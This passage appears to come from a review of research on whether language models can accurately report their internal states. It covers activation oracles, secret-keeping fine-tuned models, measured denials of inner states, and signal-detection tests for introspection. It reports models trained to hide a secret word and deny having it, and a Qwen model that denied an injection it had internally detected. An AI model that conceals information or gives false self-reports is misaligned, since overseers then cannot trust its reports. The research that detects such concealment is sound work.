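Instead of asking a model about itself, researchers can give its activations to a second model. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations in ordinary language. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one of the recorded activation vectors v to the activations h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

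h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The oracle learned from about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the recorded activations.

The researchers then tested oracles on models that others had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty of these gave users hints about a secret word without stating it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, while the best earlier method for reading a model's internals did so 4 per cent of the time. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, before fine-tuning.

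This independence makes an oracle useful for checking self-reports. Training a model to deny a secret changes its answers, but its activations may still contain the secret, and the oracle has not been trained to deny it. If a model's answer is that it has no secret word, but the oracle's is "moon", researchers know what to investigate. Agreement between the two answers is weaker evidence, because an oracle that began as a copy of the model may share its mistakes.

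Oracles also make frequent errors, since their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists false details and vague answers among the main problems. Another is text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and bases its answer on that. The answer may be correct, but a reader could give the same answer from the transcript alone.

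Sampling several answers helps to filter out false details. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases remained. An oracle used this way can confirm some self-reports but will give no usable answer for most.

### Phrases, classifiers and denials

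Training can improve how a report sounds without improving the model's access to its states. In the simplest case, the model just learns a phrase. If nearly every training example contains a hidden fault, the model can earn its reward by always reporting one. Introspection adapters have a milder version of this problem when they wrongly report behaviours from their training set. The model may also learn a classifier for one kind of intervention, as Gemma did with concept vectors. Its reports then depend on a real internal change but don't cover other kinds of change.

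Training can also teach a model to deny having internal states. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, measured such denials in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model had to choose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, respond to it, and then describe what its thinking had been like. The models denied having preferences in 11.4 per cent of conversations and, in the final survey, denied having experiences in 18.0 per cent.

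The rates differed greatly between developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models gave denials 82 to 95 per cent of the time at both stages, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1 rarely denied having preferences (5 per cent) but usually denied having experiences (85 per cent). DeTure concludes that developers train models to deny inner states, and argues that this makes the models' other self-reports less trustworthy.

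The differences between developers make trained denial plausible, but the study did not examine how those developers trained their models. It also had no independent measure of the models' internal states, so it can show that a model's statements are inconsistent, but not which of them are false. A model that picks a writing prompt and then denies having preferences may be wrong about its preferences, or may just have complied with a request to pick one. A model trained to claim a rich inner life would score very well on this benchmark even if its self-reports were no more accurate.

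Injection experiments provide better evidence that training can change what a model reports without changing the information it has, because the experimenters know what they injected. Some of Lindsey's Claude models did better with post-training that avoided refusals, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs inside Qwen that it had detected an injection even when it denied one. But a model that is less reluctant to report injections can also give more false alarms, as Gemma did.

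### Separating access from fluency

Comparing detections with false alarms can show whether training has made a model more sensitive to injections or just more willing to report them. Suppose that before training, a model detects 16 per cent of injections and raises false alarms in 2 per cent of trials without one. After training, the figures are 50 and 15 per cent. Its d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, is about 1.05 in both cases, so the model has only become more willing to report. If false alarms had stayed at 2 per cent, d′ would have risen to about 2.05.

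Even then, the model might have learned to detect only one kind of change. For a convincing test, researchers would train it to report some kinds of internal state, such as injected concepts and implanted behaviours, and test it on another, such as which of two rules it had just used to choose a flat. They would switch the rule by altering the model's activations, without changing the text, and check whether the report switched too. They would include trials in which the model's usual answer was wrong.

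The test would also need two outside predictors trained on the same examples as the model. One should be a near twin of the model that receives the same text but does not undergo the change, and the other should be a probe on the model's activations. If the model is more accurate than the twin, its report uses information that the text doesn't contain. If the probe is as accurate as the model on the new kind of state, the information was easy to read from outside, and the model's report may be no more than a built-in version of the same classifier.
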